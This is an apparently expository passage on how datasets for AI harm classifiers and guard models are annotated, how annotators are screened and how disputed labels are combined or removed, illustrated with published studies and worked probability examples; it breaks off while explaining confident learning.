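Filtering out harmful text is reasonable for a chatbot, which is safer without training on how to make a pathogen more infectious, but it is a poor approach for a guard model. A classifier trained on few examples of slurs, or of people quoting and discussing them, has less to go on when distinguishing abuse from a question about an old letter that contains slurs. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, which found that removing toxic text from pretraining data made models worse at classifying toxicity. Developers who build a guard model on the same filtered base as their chatbot risk the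 same loss.

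## Writing instructions and screening annotators

After selecting the text, a team has to tell annotators how to label it and decide whose labels to keep. The second step depends on the instructions, because the team can only judge an annotator's answers against what it asked for.

### One reading of harm or many

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of instructions. Prescriptive instructions define harm in detail and ask annotators to apply that definition even if they disagree with it. Descriptive instructions ask annotators for their own opinions, so the labels resemble survey answers. A social media company that wants a classifier to enforce its rules needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher comparing what different groups find hateful needs descriptive ones. Many dataset makers never choose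 between the two, and their labels neither capture a meaningful range of beliefs nor apply one belief consistently.

To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 annotators:

| Instructions | Matching labels | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally find the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
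| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Annotators who received the short definition disagreed as often as those giving personal opinions, and on much the same posts, so they probably relied on their own views. A team whose policy is only a sentence or two long may be collecting opinions while believing it is applying a rule.

Under prescriptive instructions, low agreement points to annotator mistakes or unclear guidelines. Under descriptive instructions, a kappa of 0.20 shows that people hold different views of these tweets, and is little evidence of how well they did the task. A team that asks for opinions and then removes annotators to raise kappa discards some of the opinions it set out to collect.

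Another advantage of detailed guidelines is that outsiders can read them and object. But even long ones, such as the 300 pages for Facebook's moderators that leaked in 2021, can't settle every case.

### Labels without a definition

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset is a prominent case of descriptive instructions. For the harmlessness part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies, then picked the more harmful of two replies. Anthropic let them decide what counted as harmful to get more varied data. Developers have since trained more than 200 models on the dataset.

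*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) audited the resulting dataset and found that the crowdworkers' ideas of harm varied widely. Some asked about bestiality or violent crime, while one asked what the chatbot would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset has no labels for severity, so both kinds of conversation carry the same weight in training.

The auditors also hand-labelled about 4,200 of the replies that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the chatbot declined or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot had failed, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative.

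A definition of harm would not have prevented most of this. When both replies are harmful, even an annotator with perfect guidelines must choose one, so the 43.7% mainly reflects the chatbot's output and the forced choice. The labels fairly record which reply was less bad. Problems arise when a developer treats "less harmful" as "harmless", or when a model trained on the labels learns to give useless answers because annotators preferred them to toxic ones.

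### Reasons outside the categories

Giving annotators a list of harms doesn't stop them from basing their ratings on other reasons. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, studied 5,372 comments from 637 people who rated AI-generated images. The full set had 1,000 images, each paired with the prompt that produced it, and each person saw about 50. The form offered three main types of harm: bias, sexually explicit imagery and violence.

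Many comments gave reasons that fit none of these. Some annotators found distorted faces disturbing, and one read a distortion as a sign of pain. Another worried that people would mistake red paint for blood. Others judged the prompt, although the instructions told them to focus on the image. They wrote that a racist prompt had produced a harmless picture. Words for fear appeared 233 times, most often about violent images and second most often about images that annotators had not marked as harmful.

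A developer would probably call a deformed face a quality defect rather than a safety problem. If the guidelines don't specify how to label such an image, some annotators will mark it harmful and others won't, and a classifier trained on their labels may learn to flag badly drawn images. The annotators' comments can't show how common it is to treat poor quality as harm, though, because a third of the annotators wrote none and the 14% who each wrote more than 20 produced at least a third of the total.

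The wording of the question also changed the ratings. Annotators scored each image from 0 to 4 twice, once for how harmful they found it and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. When rating for themselves, Black annotators averaged 1.09 and white annotators 0.70, a gap of 0.39. When rating for others, they averaged 1.23 and 1.04, and the gap fell to 0.19. A team that asks only "Is this harmful?" leaves each annotator to decide whose reaction to rate.

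### Qualification tests and hidden questions

Screening usually starts before the main labeling work. In a qualification test, applicants label sample items, and the team admits those whose answers match its own. Teams also set entry conditions. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), who describe the image-rating dataset in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited participants through the research platform Prolific. Participants had to live in the United States or Britain, speak fluent English, have at least a technical or community college education, and have an approval rate of 95 or above. They also had to opt in to studies with harmful content.

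The opt-in and approval-rate conditions are reasonable, and the opt-in protects people from distress. But it probably also excludes many of the people most upset by violent or sexual images, so the remaining pool may be less sensitive than the public. The approval rate reflects how often earlier clients accepted a person's work. Harvey and colleagues noted that some clients treat all disagreement as error. An annotator who loses approval for a minority view on one task may therefore be excluded from the next.

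Once labelling starts, many teams mix in hidden questions with known answers and remove people who get too many wrong. This works well when the answer is obvious, but on borderline items it removes people for their opinions.

Suppose a team has 100 annotators. 90 read carefully, and 10 click at random between "safe" and "harmful". The team uses one hidden question to decide who stays. It could use a request for a soup recipe, which every careful annotator marks safe. Or it could use the question about a slur in an old letter, with "safe" as the known answer, even though 40% of careful annotators consider it harmful.

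| | Soup recipe | Old letter |
|---|---|---|
| Careful annotators removed | 0 of 90 | 36 of 90 |
| Random clickers removed | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Careful annotators left who object to the letter | 36 | 0 |
| Random clickers among those left | 5.3% | 8.5% |

The letter catches no more random clickers than the recipe does, and random clickers make up a larger share of the annotators who remain. But agreement on later messages that quote slurs improves, because the test has removed every careful annotator who objected to such messages. Real tests use several questions, which weakens the effect. If a test has five questions and allows one mistake, a careful annotator who objects to quoted slurs can pass with one such question but not with two.

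### Attention checks

An attention check is a hidden question so easy that only someone who isn't looking should fail it. Rastogi and colleagues included five plainly harmless images, such as a photo of an Irish dog, and expected the answer "not at all harmful". These checks avoid borderline cases, but someone who clicked "not at all harmful" every time would pass all five.

To catch such people, the team also flagged anyone who gave that answer more than 35 times. This rule can flag sincere annotators as well as lazy ones. Five raters trained in safety policy had already judged the same 1,000 images, and for 759 of them, at most two of the five had said "unsafe". An annotator who marked all of these "not at all harmful" would give that answer about 38 times in a typical batch of 50, and would be flagged for agreeing with the experts.

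Reviewers also treated consistently matching answers about harm to oneself and harm to others as a warning sign. Black annotators' averages on the two questions differed by 0.14, compared with 0.34 for white annotators, so this check may flag Black annotators more often even when they are equally careful.

The team didn't remove flagged annotators automatically. Reviewers read each person's answers, considered whether a mistake was reasonable, and could keep someone who had written thoughtful comments. The team left the low-quality annotators in the released data and excluded them only from its main results. A simpler fix would be to include a few unmistakably harmful images among the checks. This would catch people who click "not at all harmful" throughout without penalising those who find most images acceptable.

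### Who was removed from DICES

DICES, a chatbot safety dataset, lets outsiders examine a screening decision after it was made. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each of the 123 raters, all living in the United States, rated all 350 conversations, whereas most annotation projects use only three to five raters per item. The raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a "yes" to any of them marked the conversation as unsafe. The dataset also includes each rater's gender, ethnicity and age group, and a safety expert's label for every conversation.

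The team judged 19 of the 123 raters unreliable, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. These criteria concern how people worked, not whether they agreed with others, so a careful rater with unusual opinions should pass. The team excluded these 19 from its analysis but kept their ratings in the released data.

The published counts of raters before and after screening show that it removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. It removed none of the 22 Latine raters, and between 17% and 21% of each of the other ethnic groups. With so few people, some of these differences could be due to chance, and men may have rushed more often.

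Aroyo and colleagues report results only for the remaining 104 raters, so it isn't clear from their analysis how removing the others affected the labels. The change in gender balance probably had little effect. Women's share rose from 50% to 55%, which would move the average score by about 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 4 if women and men differed as much as they did in the image study. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) modelled ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations and found strong interactions between ethnicity and gender, so losing a few raters from a small subgroup, such as women of one ethnicity, could matter more than the overall balance suggests.

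DICES also shows that using expert labels as known answers can be risky. The expert and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34% of the conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse was true in 4%. A team that drew ten hidden questions at random from this set and used the expert's answers would mark the most popular answer wrong on three or four of them.

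Experts aren't always stricter. In an earlier analysis of the image ratings, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) found that for 25% of the images, most policy-trained raters said "safe" while the demographically diverse raters said "unsafe". Disagreement was greatest over bias and stereotypes. The researchers deliberately favoured disputed images, so the figure would probably be lower for an ordinary sample.

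### Removing people who disagree

The last common device needs no hidden questions. The team scores annotators by how well they agree with everyone else and removes those with the lowest scores. The simplest score is an annotator's average kappa with each of the others. A popular alternative, MACE, estimates each annotator's competence from a model of how labels arise. For annotator j and item i, the chance of giving label a is

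P(a) = θⱼ × 1[a = Tᵢ] + (1 − θⱼ) × ζⱼ(a).

Here Tᵢ is the item's one true label, and 1[a = Tᵢ] equals 1 if a is that label and 0 otherwise. Competence, θⱼ, is the chance that the annotator gives the true label on purpose. When annotators answer without regard to the item, they are "spamming", and ζⱼ(a) is how often the annotator picks label a when doing so. The model allows only these two behaviours. An annotator who reads every message carefully and who sincerely objects to quoted slurs will often disagree with the estimated true label, so the model will rate them as less competent.

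*NUTMEG* (2025) reports simulations in which standard annotator models made good annotators with systematically different views look like bad ones. Its own model allows different groups to have different true labels, and in the simulations it mostly distinguished genuine disagreement from spam. It worked less well when too few members of the minority group had labelled an item, which is likely to happen often in projects with three to five annotators per item.

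Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested agreement filters on real spammers. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered suited the test, largely because most teams hadn't published or kept the responses they rejected. The two were DICES and a survey of 207 crowdworkers, 40 of whom the survey's team had classed as spammers.

On DICES, average kappa and MACE identified spammers better than a rule of removing nobody, but only while they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and they did best at 2 to 4%. A third method, CrowdTruth, quickly did worse than removing nobody. On the survey, no method did better than removing nobody. As the filters removed more people, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine annotators. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing less than 5% of annotators, which leaves in most of the supposed spammers,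 who made up 15% of the DICES raters and 19% of the survey's.

The filters did poorly because they rely on spammers answering erratically. Most spammers' answers resembled everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Repeating one answer can even produce higher agreement than answering honestly. If 60% of honest annotators call a message safe, someone who always clicks "safe" matches 60% of them, while an honest annotator matches another only 52% of the time on average (0.6² + 0.4²).

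For DICES, this result is partly circular, because giving every conversation the same label was one criterion for classifying an annotator as unreliable. Both projects also asked annotators for their own views. A project with detailed guidelines has more reason to treat disagreement as error, so its team could probably remove more people without losing legitimate opinions.

### Members and non-members of targeted groups

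Scoring annotators by agreement is especially risky when most of them don't belong to the group a message is about. Wang and colleagues mention one image whose prompt involved the n-word. Every Black annotator who saw it rated it safe, and every other annotator rated it unsafe. Black annotators were about a fifth of the pool, so scoring by agreement would lower their scores. This is one extreme case, but a larger dataset shows the same kind of difference.

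In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had 828 people in the United States rate the toxicity of 6,822 posts about eight groups. Each post received three ratings from members of the group concerned and three from non-members. Members and non-members disagreed on 27.5% of posts. The researchers call it "missed harm" when non-members overlook harm that members see, and "amplified harm" when non-members see harm that members don't.

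Amplified harm was more common than missed harm overall, especially for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and Black people. Missed harm was more common for posts about Asian people, and the two were more evenly balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. Total disagreement was highest for posts about Black and LGBTQ+ people. If a filter removed mostly annotators who belonged to these groups, the resulting classifier could become too strict about some groups and too lenient about others, and the total number of flagged posts might hardly change.

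Some of the 27.5% would appear even between two panels from the same group, because agreement in the dataset is modest and each panel has only three people. But the two sides' ratings differed significantly in statistical tests, so chance doesn't explain all of it. The posts were written by a language model, and nearly two thirds came with invented replies, so real conversations might produce different rates.

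The source of the labels made a modest difference to classifier accuracy. Suvarna and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on three sets of labels and tested each version on 669 posts. Accuracy was 75.2% with members' labels, 74.9% with a majority vote of both sides, and 72.3% with non-members' labels. The test used members' labels as the correct answers, which favours a model trained on them, and the gap between the first two results was only about two posts. An evenly mixed panel lost almost no accuracy here, but members of a small minority would rarely make up half of an ordinary annotator pool.

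### Spam and legitimate policies

Teams should still remove spammers, because leaving them in also changes what the classifier learns. Suppose 55% of careful annotators consider a message harmful, but 15% of the whole pool clicks "safe" on everything. Only about 47% of all votes are then "harmful", so the majority label becomes "safe" because of people who never read the message. Removing their votes changes the label back to "harmful". Fleisig and colleagues suggest combining agreement scores with evidence that depends less on what an annotator believes, such as the time spent on each item and answers to unambiguous test questions.

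An operator may also want annotators to apply one view of harm, and may be entitled to insist on it. A chatbot for young children could block every slur, even in a question about an old letter, while one for historians could allow them all. An annotator on the children's project who keeps allowing quoted slurs may be careful, but is still not doing the job. Even Wang and colleagues, who want safety ratings to include more of annotators' own reasoning, accept that policy-based evaluation serves essential regulatory and design purposes.

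But the team can't fairly test people on a rule until the policy contains it. If the children's policy prohibits only "offensive language", a hidden question about the letter tests whether annotators share the test writer's reading. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guidelines they relied on for each item, which most projects never ask them to do. When someone fails a hidden question, the team can then check the guideline they cited. If it clearly contradicts their answer, the annotator made a mistake. If it supports their answer, or if no guideline covers the case, the team needs to fix the question or the policy before it removes anyone.

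## Combining labels and removing disputed items

After screening, a team has several labels for each message and usually wants to combine them into one. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed how the makers of 135 hate speech datasets did this. The most common method was a simple majority vote, used in 48 datasets. The makers of another 27 brought in annotators from outside the original pool, eight teams held meetings to discuss disagreements, and nine discarded the items annotators disagreed on.

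Majority votes, outside experts, discussion among annotators and unanimity rules all affect what a classifier learns from a disputed item, although only unanimity rules look like filters. Suppose most of five annotators, but not all, label a question about a slur in an old letter as safe. A majority vote makes it a safe example, while a unanimity rule, which keeps only items with identical labels, deletes it. An outside expert could label it either way. If the annotators meet to discuss it, they might persuade one another to agree, or they might notice that the policy doesn't mention quotation and add a sentence about it.

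Majority voting works well against careless mistakes, because three of five annotators rarely make one on the same item. It works badly when a minority notices something the others miss. An expert may know the policy better than the crowd, but using the expert's label makes the result depend on one person's reading. In DICES, the chatbot safety dataset, the expert tended to be stricter than the crowd, and switching from the majority's label to the expert's would raise the share of conversations labeled unsafe by 26 percentage points. Discussion can uncover a misreading that a vote hides, but it is slow, and a confident annotator may win over a hesitant one who was right.

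A unanimity rule becomes stricter as the number of annotators grows. If each annotator independently has a 95% chance of recognising a plainly harmful message, then three annotators will all agree on 86% of such messages, five on 77% and ten on 60%. Two teams can therefore both promise unanimous labels after applying very different filters.

### Five raters and a thousand messages

Suppose five raters independently label 1,000 messages. Of these, 300 are plainly harmful, and each rater marks them harmful with probability 0.95. Another 600 are plainly benign, and each rater marks them harmful with probability 0.03. The remaining 100 harm a group that one rater belongs to. That rater marks them harmful with probability 0.9, and the other four each do so with probability 0.2.

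A majority vote labels one of these 100 disputed messages harmful if at least three raters do. When the group's rater says "harmful", at least two of the other four must join in, which has a probability of 0.181. When the group's rater says "safe", at least three of the others must say "harmful", which has a probability of 0.027. Together:

0.9 × 0.181 + 0.1 × 0.027 ≈ 0.165

Majority vote labels about 17 of the 100 items as harmful. A unanimity rule keeps an item only if all five raters agree. All five say "harmful" with probability 0.9 × 0.2⁴, or about 0.001, and all five say "safe" with probability 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.041. The rule therefore keeps about 4 of the 100 items, nearly all labelled safe.

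The table compares these two rules with some alternatives. The expert settles only the messages the raters split on, and we assume the expert judges each kind of message as a rater with the same background would. Discussion has no row because its result depends on who persuades whom.

| Rule | Disputed: harmful | Disputed: safe | Disputed: deleted | Plain: mislabelled | Plain: deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
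| Majority vote | 17 | 83 | 0 | under 1 | 0 |
| Unanimity | 0 | 4 | 96 | 0 | 153 |
| Expert from the group | 86 | 14 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Expert from outside the group | 19 | 81 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Harmful if two raters say so | 55 | 45 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Harmful if one rater says so | 96 | 4 | 0 | 85 | 0 |

The unanimity rule leaves about 232 plainly harmful messages, 515 plainly benign ones and 4 disputed ones. Disputed messages fall from 10% of the data to 0.6%, and kappa rises from about 0.75 to a perfect 1.

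About three in five of the 248 deleted messages are plain ones on which an annotator made a mistake, so an engineer who checked a sample would probably be reassured. But a majority vote would have labelled nearly all of those plain messages correctly. On these numbers, the unanimity rule removes a quarter of the data and corrects less than one label.

Reweighting can't undo the damage to the disputed kind of message. Counting each of the four remaining messages about 24 times would restore the original number, but about 97% of them would be labeled "safe", even though 34% of the original votes on this kind of message were "harmful".

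Hiring more raters in the same proportions doesn't help either. With fifteen raters, three of them from the group, a majority vote would label only about 6 of the 100 disputed messages harmful. More votes make the result a more reliable estimate of the majority view, which is that these messages are safe.

If the threshold is lowered to two "harmful" votes, 55 of the disputed messages become harmful examples, with about five benign ones mislabelled. A team that worries more about missed harm than about false alarms could reasonably prefer this to a majority vote. Some teams set their own thresholds. *Bielik Guard* (2026) describes a Polish guard model whose makers counted a text as belonging to a harm category if at least 60% of annotators put it there. That means three votes out of five, which is a simple majority, or six out of ten. They trained the model on the percentages and used the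 60% threshold only for testing, but set the threshold for the model's predictions at 50%. If 55% of annotators considered a text hateful and the model predicted exactly that, the test would count it as a false alarm.

Tallying the votes also discards information about who cast them. Suppose exactly one of the five raters marks a message harmful. If that vote comes from the group's rater, there is a 70% chance that the message is one of the disputed kind. If it comes from one of the other four, the chance is only 6%, and the vote is probably a slip. The tally is four to one in both cases, so a team can separate most of the slips from most of the judgements only if it stores who cast each vote, rather than just the final label.

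These probabilities are invented, and real raters don't divide so neatly, since members of the same group also disagree with each other. In many projects, each message gets only three raters drawn from a large pool. If one in five people in the pool belongs to the group, about half of the messages will have no rater from it.

### Training with and without disputed tweets

Deleting disputed items could still be worthwhile if it produces a better classifier. *Agreeing to Disagree* was an early test of this. It collected tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and the Black Lives Matter movement, and had five Americans label each one as offensive or not. To catch careless work, it included a tweet with a known answer in every batch of five. It discarded the batch if the worker got that tweet wrong, and removed all work by people who scored below 70% on the known answers.

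This left 10,753 tweets. The annotators agreed unanimously on about 43% of them and split three to two on about 28%. The second figure is high because the team had deliberately chosen many tweets on which a set of automatic classifiers disagreed. The team then built three training sets of 900 tweets, one for each level of agreement, with equal numbers of offensive and inoffensive tweets in each. Using majority labels throughout, they trained the same model on different combinations:

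| Training tweets | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 900 | 0.746 |
| Four to one | 900 | 0.734 |
| Three to two | 900 | 0.639 |
| Unanimous and four to one | 1,800 | 0.755 |
| Unanimous and three to two | 1,800 | 0.723 |
| All three | 2,700 | 0.745 |
| All three, with random labels on the three-to-two tweets | 2,700 | 0.719 |

Training on the 900 unanimous tweets worked as well as training on all 2,700, which is a strong argument for using unanimous items when a team can afford only a few labels. Deleting disputed items gains little if the team has already paid for the full set. Dropping the tweets on which annotators split three to two from the full set raised F1 by 0.01, and by only 0.004 when the model had first trained on a large general dataset of abuse.

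In the last row, replacing the disputed labels with coin flips reduced F1 from 0.745 to 0.719, and from 0.639 to 0.505 for a model trained only on three-to-two tweets. The majority's choice on a disputed tweet therefore carries some information, though less than a unanimous label does.

The same team checked a well-known benchmark, the English test set of the 2020 OffensEval competition, on which most systems had scored above 0.90. They collected five new labels for each of 1,173 tweets in the set, and annotators agreed unanimously or four to one on more than 90% of them. The competing systems averaged an F1 of 0.915 on the unanimous tweets and 0.656 on the three-to-two ones, so the high overall scores were probably due in large part to easy tweets.

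OffensEval's high agreement could have arisen without filtering out disputed tweets. The team estimated that about 88% of the 400,000 tweets in its own pool would also have high agreement, mainly because most tweets are obviously inoffensive. But the offensive tweets in the OffensEval sample look less typical, since annotators split three to two on only 20% of them, compared with an estimated 39% of those in the larger pool. Part of this gap may come from the instructions, because annotators of the OffensEval tweets had to count any profanity as offensive, and profanity is easy to spot. Even so, a benchmark can match ordinary tweets in overall agreement and still contain unusually clear examples of harm.

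### What low scores on disputed items mean

Newer experiments tend to keep disputed items and change how training uses their labels, so they don't test deletion directly. They do confirm that classifiers score worse where people disagree. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) found the same drop in several models on the tweets from *Agreeing to Disagree*. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had native speakers, three per dialect, label 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic for sexism. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted with a few examples, and two models trained on the majority labels got 30 to 45% of the disputed comments wrong, compared with 9 to 23% of the unanimous ones.

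A high error rate on disputed comments is partly a result of using the majority vote as the label. When three annotators split two to one, the dissenter counts as wrong, so an annotator picked at random disagrees with the label a third of the time. The models did about as well as that on many of the disputed comments. They failed more clearly on the unanimous comments, where the human error rate is zero by definition.

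Bazaid and Zubiaga also cite an Algerian dataset whose makers kept only the comments on which all three annotators agreed. If Bazaid and Zubiaga had done the same with their test data, they would have reported error rates of 9 to 23% for the same models. Each of their panels had two men and one woman, so under a majority vote the men could overrule the woman on whether a comment demeans women.

A unanimity rule can also change the class balance. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts and, in the test set, on 68% of offensive posts, 51% of hateful posts and 36% of normal ones. Keeping only unanimous posts would cut the share of offensive posts in the test set from 28% to 18% and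 raise the share of normal posts from 41% to 52%.

If a team applied the same rule to its training data, the classifier would become more lenient. The rule would keep harmful posts of either kind about 64% as often as normal ones, which could raise the classifier's threshold from 50% to about 61%.

Many of these deletions would be unnecessary for a classifier that only has to separate safe posts from harmful ones. In 43% of the disputed test posts, the annotators disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. If the policy prohibits both, all three agreed that the post broke it. A team should therefore merge the categories before it checks for agreement, or it will delete posts that every annotator considered harmful.

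On the original hate speech task, a model trained on majority labels was right about 80% of the time on posts where annotators agreed and 58% where they disagreed. It was also overconfident. When it chose the wrong label for a post that annotators had split only between "hateful" and "offensive", it gave that label an average probability of 71%. A moderation team that sends only low-confidence posts to human reviewers would miss many of these errors.

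### How much disagreement is plain error

Deleting disputed items makes most sense if annotators disagree because they make mistakes. Bazaid and Zubiaga's nine annotators disagreed on 34% of all comments but made few obvious mistakes. On 450 hidden comments with clear answers, each annotator was right at least 95% of the time. When they saw 96 comments again in a later batch, they repeated their earlier answer 93.4% of the time on average.

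These figures give a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement is random. Suppose all three annotators had the same chance p of calling a given comment sexist. One annotator asked twice would then give different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), and three annotators asked once would split with probability 3p(1 − p). The share of split comments should therefore be 1.5 times the share on which annotators contradict themselves, or about 10%. The actual share was more than three times that, so most of the splits seem to come from lasting differences between annotators. The estimate rests on only 96 repeated comments, and some annotators may have remembered their first answer. Still, randomness could explain all the splits only if annotators had contradicted themselves on about 23% of the repeats.

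Muhumuza and colleagues also looked for carelessness by comparing the words that HateXplain's annotators had highlighted to justify their labels. Among posts disputed only between "hateful" and "offensive", 58% of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels shared more than half of their highlighted words, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. These annotators had evidently noticed the same thing and judged it differently, which is evidence against inattention. It doesn't rule out misunderstanding, because two people can highlight the same slur even if one of them has misunderstood the definition of hate speech.

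Schouten and colleagues went through disagreements one at a time for ToxiREX, their dataset of Reddit comments. The annotators rechecked their own answers while looking at everyone else's and corrected any mistakes. Nearly half of the disagreements over whether a comment implied something negative or positive were mistakes, compared with around a tenth of those over whether it referred to the past, present or future.

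The review was small and left out disputes about harm itself, but the procedure is useful because it corrected mistakes without deleting anything. Asking annotators to recheck split items takes more work than requiring unanimity, but it keeps real disputes in the data.

An annotator can also be consistently wrong. Oesterling and colleagues looked for consistent errors among the human raters of DICES. They fitted a small set of readable rules to each rater's labels. For example, a rule might classify a conversation as unsafe if it contains a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject. They fitted another set to the safety expert's labels and looked for rules that only the rater's set contained.

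If a rater's extra rules are all about what the user said, the rater probably judged the user instead of the chatbot. Other raters had extra rules about the chatbot's behaviour. Some objected to deflections, or to friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic, which might encourage the user to go on. The policy didn't clearly cover either behaviour, though the expert marked the follow-up questions safe.

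Majority vote treats all these raters alike. Suppose a third of them misjudge the user and another third object to follow-up questions. If a conversation has only an offensive user or only a follow-up question, the other raters outvote the group that objects. If it has both, the two groups would form a majority for "unsafe", and the label would combine an error with a reasonable objection. Clearer instructions and a new sentence in the policy would deal with both without deleting the conversation.

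### Group views that a majority vote erases

Oesterling and colleagues used the same method to test whether groups of raters had different rules. They took the majority vote within each age, gender, ethnic and education group in DICES, fitted rules to it, and compared these with the rules for the overall majority vote. Most groups had rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A classifier trained on the overall majority's labels would learn that those conversations are harmless.

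One user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot answered kindly, then changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters called this unsafe, perhaps because it resembled medical advice, while raters with less education called it safe.

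Group-specific rules explained a smaller part of the disagreement for women, white raters, Generation Z and people with college degrees. Each was the largest group in its category, so its members had the most influence on the overall majority and were the least likely to be outvoted.

The evidence for any single group is thin because there are only 350 conversations, and a rule may rest on one or two of them. Oesterling and colleagues appear to have used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom the DICES team had judged unreliable, so some unusual rules may reflect careless rating. Oesterling's team also doesn't claim that a person's background causes their view of safety.

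Their count of erased views is also one-sided, because it includes conversations that a group found unsafe and the majority found safe, but not the reverse. In ModelCitizens, the dataset of posts about eight groups, outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none than missed harm that members saw. A majority vote can therefore also make a classifier too strict with a group's own way of talking.

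This matters for the fix that Oesterling and colleagues suggest, which is to add the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's. The combined rules would flag anything that either the majority or one of these groups considers unsafe. Like the one-vote rule in the five-rater example, this catches more of the harm that a majority overlooks but also raises more false alarms. The increase in false alarms should be smaller here, because a single careless rater can't usually swing a group's majority. But no group could use the combined rules to argue that a message is harmless.

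### When to keep only agreed items

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives an explicit reason for preferring agreement. The benchmark is meant to measure how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. The team had no objective way to tell which proposals were good, so they had to use researchers' opinions as the correct answers. The correct answer is unclear when researchers disagree, so the team looked for cases where researchers agree. Although TASTE doesn't cover harmful content, the same reasoning applies to any test that treats human opinion as the truth.

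Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, with four people assigned to each set of three. They first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores. The team compared each person's preferences with those of the other pair, who hadn't taken part in that person's discussion. This is a better check than agreement within a pair, where one person may simply have given way to the other.

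Agreement with the other pair was 53% before discussion, barely better than chance, and 49% after. Among judgements that researchers had made with strong confidence, it rose from 59% to 68%. Both discussion and selecting for strong confidence seem to have been necessary to reach 68%. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion were made with strong confidence, so chance could explain some of these changes, but they give no sign that discussion alone makes labels more reliable.

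The team also required a gap of at least two points between the two proposals' scores in each pair. For proposals answering the same question, this raised agreement from 68% to 83% and cut the number of usable pairs from 58 to 18. After adding pairs of proposals answering different questions and limiting how often any proposal could appear, they had 92 pairs, with estimated agreement of 77%.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9%, someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. In 23%, the researchers expected different results, for example about how well a technique would generalise. In another 21%, they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. Selecting for agreement can remove cases of all four kinds, so the benchmark is likely to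 contain fewer cases where researchers disagreed because they valued different qualities, as well as fewer where someone misread the proposal.

Removing comparisons is a reasonable trade-off for TASTE, because a test needs answers that its makers can defend, and the team reports how many comparisons each step removed. A safety team can use the same argument to justify a test set of agreed items, which shows whether a classifier handles plain cases correctly. The safety team also needs a second set of disputed items to see whether the classifier labels them harmful, because a guard model must still classify a user's question about a slur in an old letter.

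The case for filtering training data is different because it depends on whether the classifier learns better. *Agreeing to Disagree* cites a 2015 study by Emily Jamison and Iryna Gurevych, which found that removing low-agreement examples improved classifiers on four of five language tasks. A small team with a limited budget and a detailed policy has good reason to start with clear examples. The argument weakens as the dataset grows, because thousands more clear examples teach a classifier little about where the boundary lies.

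Some developers now select difficult prompts instead. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes a dataset drawn from prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified. On the 225 prompts labelled by more than one person, agreement was moderate (kappa 0.55), as its developers had expected for borderline cases. Requiring unanimous labels would remove many of the prompts they had set out to collect.

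## Correcting or deleting labels treated as errors

Even after a vote, some labels are plainly wrong, and paying people to recheck them all is expensive. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* that ten judgements on each of the two million comments in Civil Comments, a public toxicity dataset with seven label categories, would cost about $2 million. Teams therefore use programs to find suspicious labels, then delete or change them. These programs need only one label per message, so they also work on datasets with no record of individual votes.

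### Confident learning, step by step

A popular method is confident learning, described in *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) and released with free software called cleanlab. A team using it first trains a classifier on part of the data and has it predict the labels of the rest. The team repeats this with different parts until every message has a prediction from a model that never saw its label, because a model that had seen the label might have memorised it.

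Next, the team sets a threshold for each class. The threshold for class j is the average probability that the model gives to j among the messages labelled j:

tⱼ = mean of p(j | x) over all messages x labelled j

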